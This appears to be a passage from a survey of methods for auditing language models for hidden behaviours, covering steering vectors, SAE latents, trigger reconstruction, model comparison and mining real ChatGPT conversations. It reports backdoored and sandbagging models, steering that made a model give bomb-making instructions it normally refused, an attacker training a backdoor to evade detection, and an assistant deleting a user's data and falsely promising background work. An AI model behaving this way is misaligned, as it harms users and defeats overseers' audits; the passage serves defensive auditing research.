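An auditor with access to the internals can also reverse the order of the pipeline, starting inside the model and working outwards to a behaviour. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post from a 2024 research programme, does this by learning steering vectors without choosing any behaviour for them to produce. In simplified form, the method adds a vector θ of fixed length to the state at an early layer and adjusts its direction to maximise

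Σ ‖h(θ) − h(0)‖²

where h is the state at a later layer, with and without the vector, and the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt. A direction that has a large effect downstream for its size is probably one that the model uses. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reword the reply.

The method needs only one prompt. It learned 32 vectors at right angles to one another from a request for bomb-making instructions that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model normally refuses. Most only led the model to rephrase its refusal, but two made it answer as if the question came from a fantasy game, and two made it give real instructions. In a much smaller model, the method detected a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, from a single arithmetic prompt without the trigger, but it failed on subtler backdoors.

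If the vector is too short, the reply hardly changes, and if it is too long, the reply becomes gibberish. Because the objective rewards any large change, someone has to read the replies to find the dangerous ones. A vector shows that the model can produce a behaviour when steered, but it doesn't provide an input that elicits the behaviour. Shih and colleagues found that steering can work through states that the model doesn't reach by itself. Patching between the steered and unsteered runs would trace the effect of the vector, which may differ from the effect of a real trigger.

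Qin, Hua and colleagues work backwards from a known bad action to the circumstances that would trigger it. They consider only meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028, and not arbitrary strings. They learn steering vectors that make the model perform the action on prompts without the trigger, then compare these vectors with SAE latents and use the latents' labels to guess the trigger. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, possibly because many directions can force an action and the trigger uses only one of them.

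### Prompts that activate a chosen latent

A suspicious latent is more useful if the auditor can find an input that activates it. The search algorithms described earlier can look for one by maximising the latent's activation instead of the probability of a reply, and the auditor then reads what the model does with that input. Unlike steering, this gives the auditor an input, which can serve as one half of a contrast pair if the model misbehaves on it. The search may also return gibberish that activates the latent but lacks the meaning the latent usually represents, much as suffix optimisation can find gibberish that produces the desired opening of a reply.

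Choosing the latent is harder. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a fixed sequence of words appears. They found SAE latents that almost perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. But switching off the latents in the attention and MLP layers rarely stopped the language switch, and activating them rarely caused it.

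That finding is discouraging for an auditor who wants to repair the model, but less so for one looking for the trigger. A latent that only detects a trigger is still a good search target, because any input that strongly activates it may contain something like the trigger. But Antoun and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. An auditor without the trigger would have to pick the right latent from many thousands by its label.

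### Reconstructing a hidden trigger

Sometimes the model has memorised the trigger and can be made to reveal it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner for backdoors planted by poisoning a model's training data. The scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour.

The scanner first gives the model only the fixed tokens that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. AuditBench's agents used nearly the same method to make a model write the user's message. Models with backdoors often respond by reproducing poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects outputs under 510 sampling settings, groups similar ones, and keeps pieces of text that appear in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group.

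The internals come in at the next step, which picks out the trigger from these pieces. The scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs:

- The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate. Real triggers mostly attend to themselves, as if the model processed them separately.
- The model's output becomes more predictable, because the backdoor narrows what it will write.
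- The output differs sharply from what the model would write without the candidate.

A candidate can set off a backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, single tokens from a five-token trigger worked about half the time, while some larger models needed more of the trigger.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. By the same reasoning as for zero hits in random draws, no false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%. If one model in a thousand in a public repository had a backdoor and the false alarm rate were 5%, the scanner would flag about 57 clean models for each backdoored one it caught.

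The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. The second sign is weaker when the backdoor produces varied outputs, such as insecure code, than when it produces a fixed phrase. If the scanner recovers a working trigger, the auditor can run the same prompt with and without it, then use patching as usual.

An auditor who can't recover the trigger can still monitor the deployed model for signs that someone has used it. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Some used general contrast pairs with no information about the trigger. A backdoor trained to evade such a probe might not show the same signal.

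### Comparing the suspect with another model

Even without an input that elicits the behaviour, an auditor can compare the model with a version from before the suspicious training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) cast doubt on planted behaviours as stand-ins for natural ones, but its finding is useful to an auditor whose model was narrowly trained.

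The method runs both versions of the model on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training. For each of the first five tokens, it averages the difference between their middle-layer states across the texts. It then converts these average differences into words, and adds them to the fine-tuned model's states as steering vectors. The words reflected the subject of the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments". When steered, a model that had learned false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with a recipe.

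The study covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 that received these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only prompt the models. It was over 30 times as good at identifying specific details, which the prompting agents hardly ever got right.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, caused by all the training examples sharing a subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. The trace is also only a clue to the subject of the training. The auditor still has to work out whether the training led to harmful behaviour and on which inputs, but can focus the search on that subject.

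Sometimes the auditor doesn't have the earlier version. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a substitute from another public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts until its internal states match those of the suspect model. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the substitute learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not the hidden one. They then score any new prompt x by how far the two models disagree:

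s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_substitute(x), h_suspect(x)))

The sum runs over the layers, and cos measures how closely two states point in the same direction. Computing the score doesn't require the model to write a reply.

In Haselhorst and colleagues' main example, the backdoor makes the model quote Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither kind of prompt sets off the backdoor, but together they suggest the trigger. The disagreement spreads to inputs similar in meaning to the trigger, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger itself.

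Across eight backdoored models, the method's rankings of groups scored 0.40 to 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. The method also worked on a sandbagging model, where multiple-choice questions stood out strongly. It found only a weak signal for political censorship in two Chinese models, and in one of them no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

The test was easier for the method than a real audit would be. A language model with no information about the backdoors wrote most of the prompt groups, but the researchers specified a few that were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method isn't expected to locate arbitrary triggers, such as a random string, from ordinary prompts, because ordinary prompts aren't close to them in meaning.

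Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to stay close to the public one, and argue that this attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. With the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. A milder setting is more worrying because the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the group fell to 31st, so an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it. An attacker might accept a weaker backdoor that is harder to find. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove the absence of a backdoor.

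They also used their own backdoors to check the Microsoft scanner. They found only weak evidence of memorised training examples in one of them, so the scanner may not work on triggers of this kind. They report that their method can strengthen that evidence, so it may help to use the method and the scanner together.

### Failures that turn up in real use

Auditors can also look for failures in real usage. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations whose users allow the company to use their data. Reasoning models flag conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, check whether the assistant did something wrong that might explain the change, and group the problems into recurring types, so nobody has to specify the failures in advance.

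In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to remove cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows and offered no backup, and the user replied that all their data was gone. An auditor reading only the code could easily have missed the problem, because it depended on what the user had meant. In another conversation, the assistant promised for hours to finish work in the background, which it could not do. Some failures were much milder, such as ending almost every message with the same offer of further help.

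Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates. Doubling the rate only halves the number of conversations the judges have to read for each violation, so the judges' ability to recognise a failure matters more than the filter. On a test set with expert labels, GPT-5 was better than the earlier models o3 and o1 at finding real problems and rating their severity. The test set contained more failures than ordinary traffic does, so a larger share of the judges' alarms would be false in real use. As a check, the judges recovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone.

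This avoids the main weakness of the earlier methods because it draws on millions of inputs from real users. These inputs are also less likely to look like a test to the model. The drawback is that the method finds a failure only after someone has experienced it, which is acceptable for nagging but not for a catastrophic failure. The filter will also miss failures that please the user, such as flattery. Sheahan describes one case that it caught partly by luck. A user wanted help with a message asking someone for a gift card, which looked like a romance scam, and the judge flagged it only because the message itself expressed distress.

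Each failure found this way comes with an eliciting input that a real user wrote. The auditor can edit this prompt to look for the cause, as CHIVE does, and use an edited version that no longer fails as the partner for patching. For the spreadsheet macro, adding a sentence saying that only certain cells should be removed would probably prevent the failure. For a failure that builds up over a long conversation, finding a matching partner would again be difficult.
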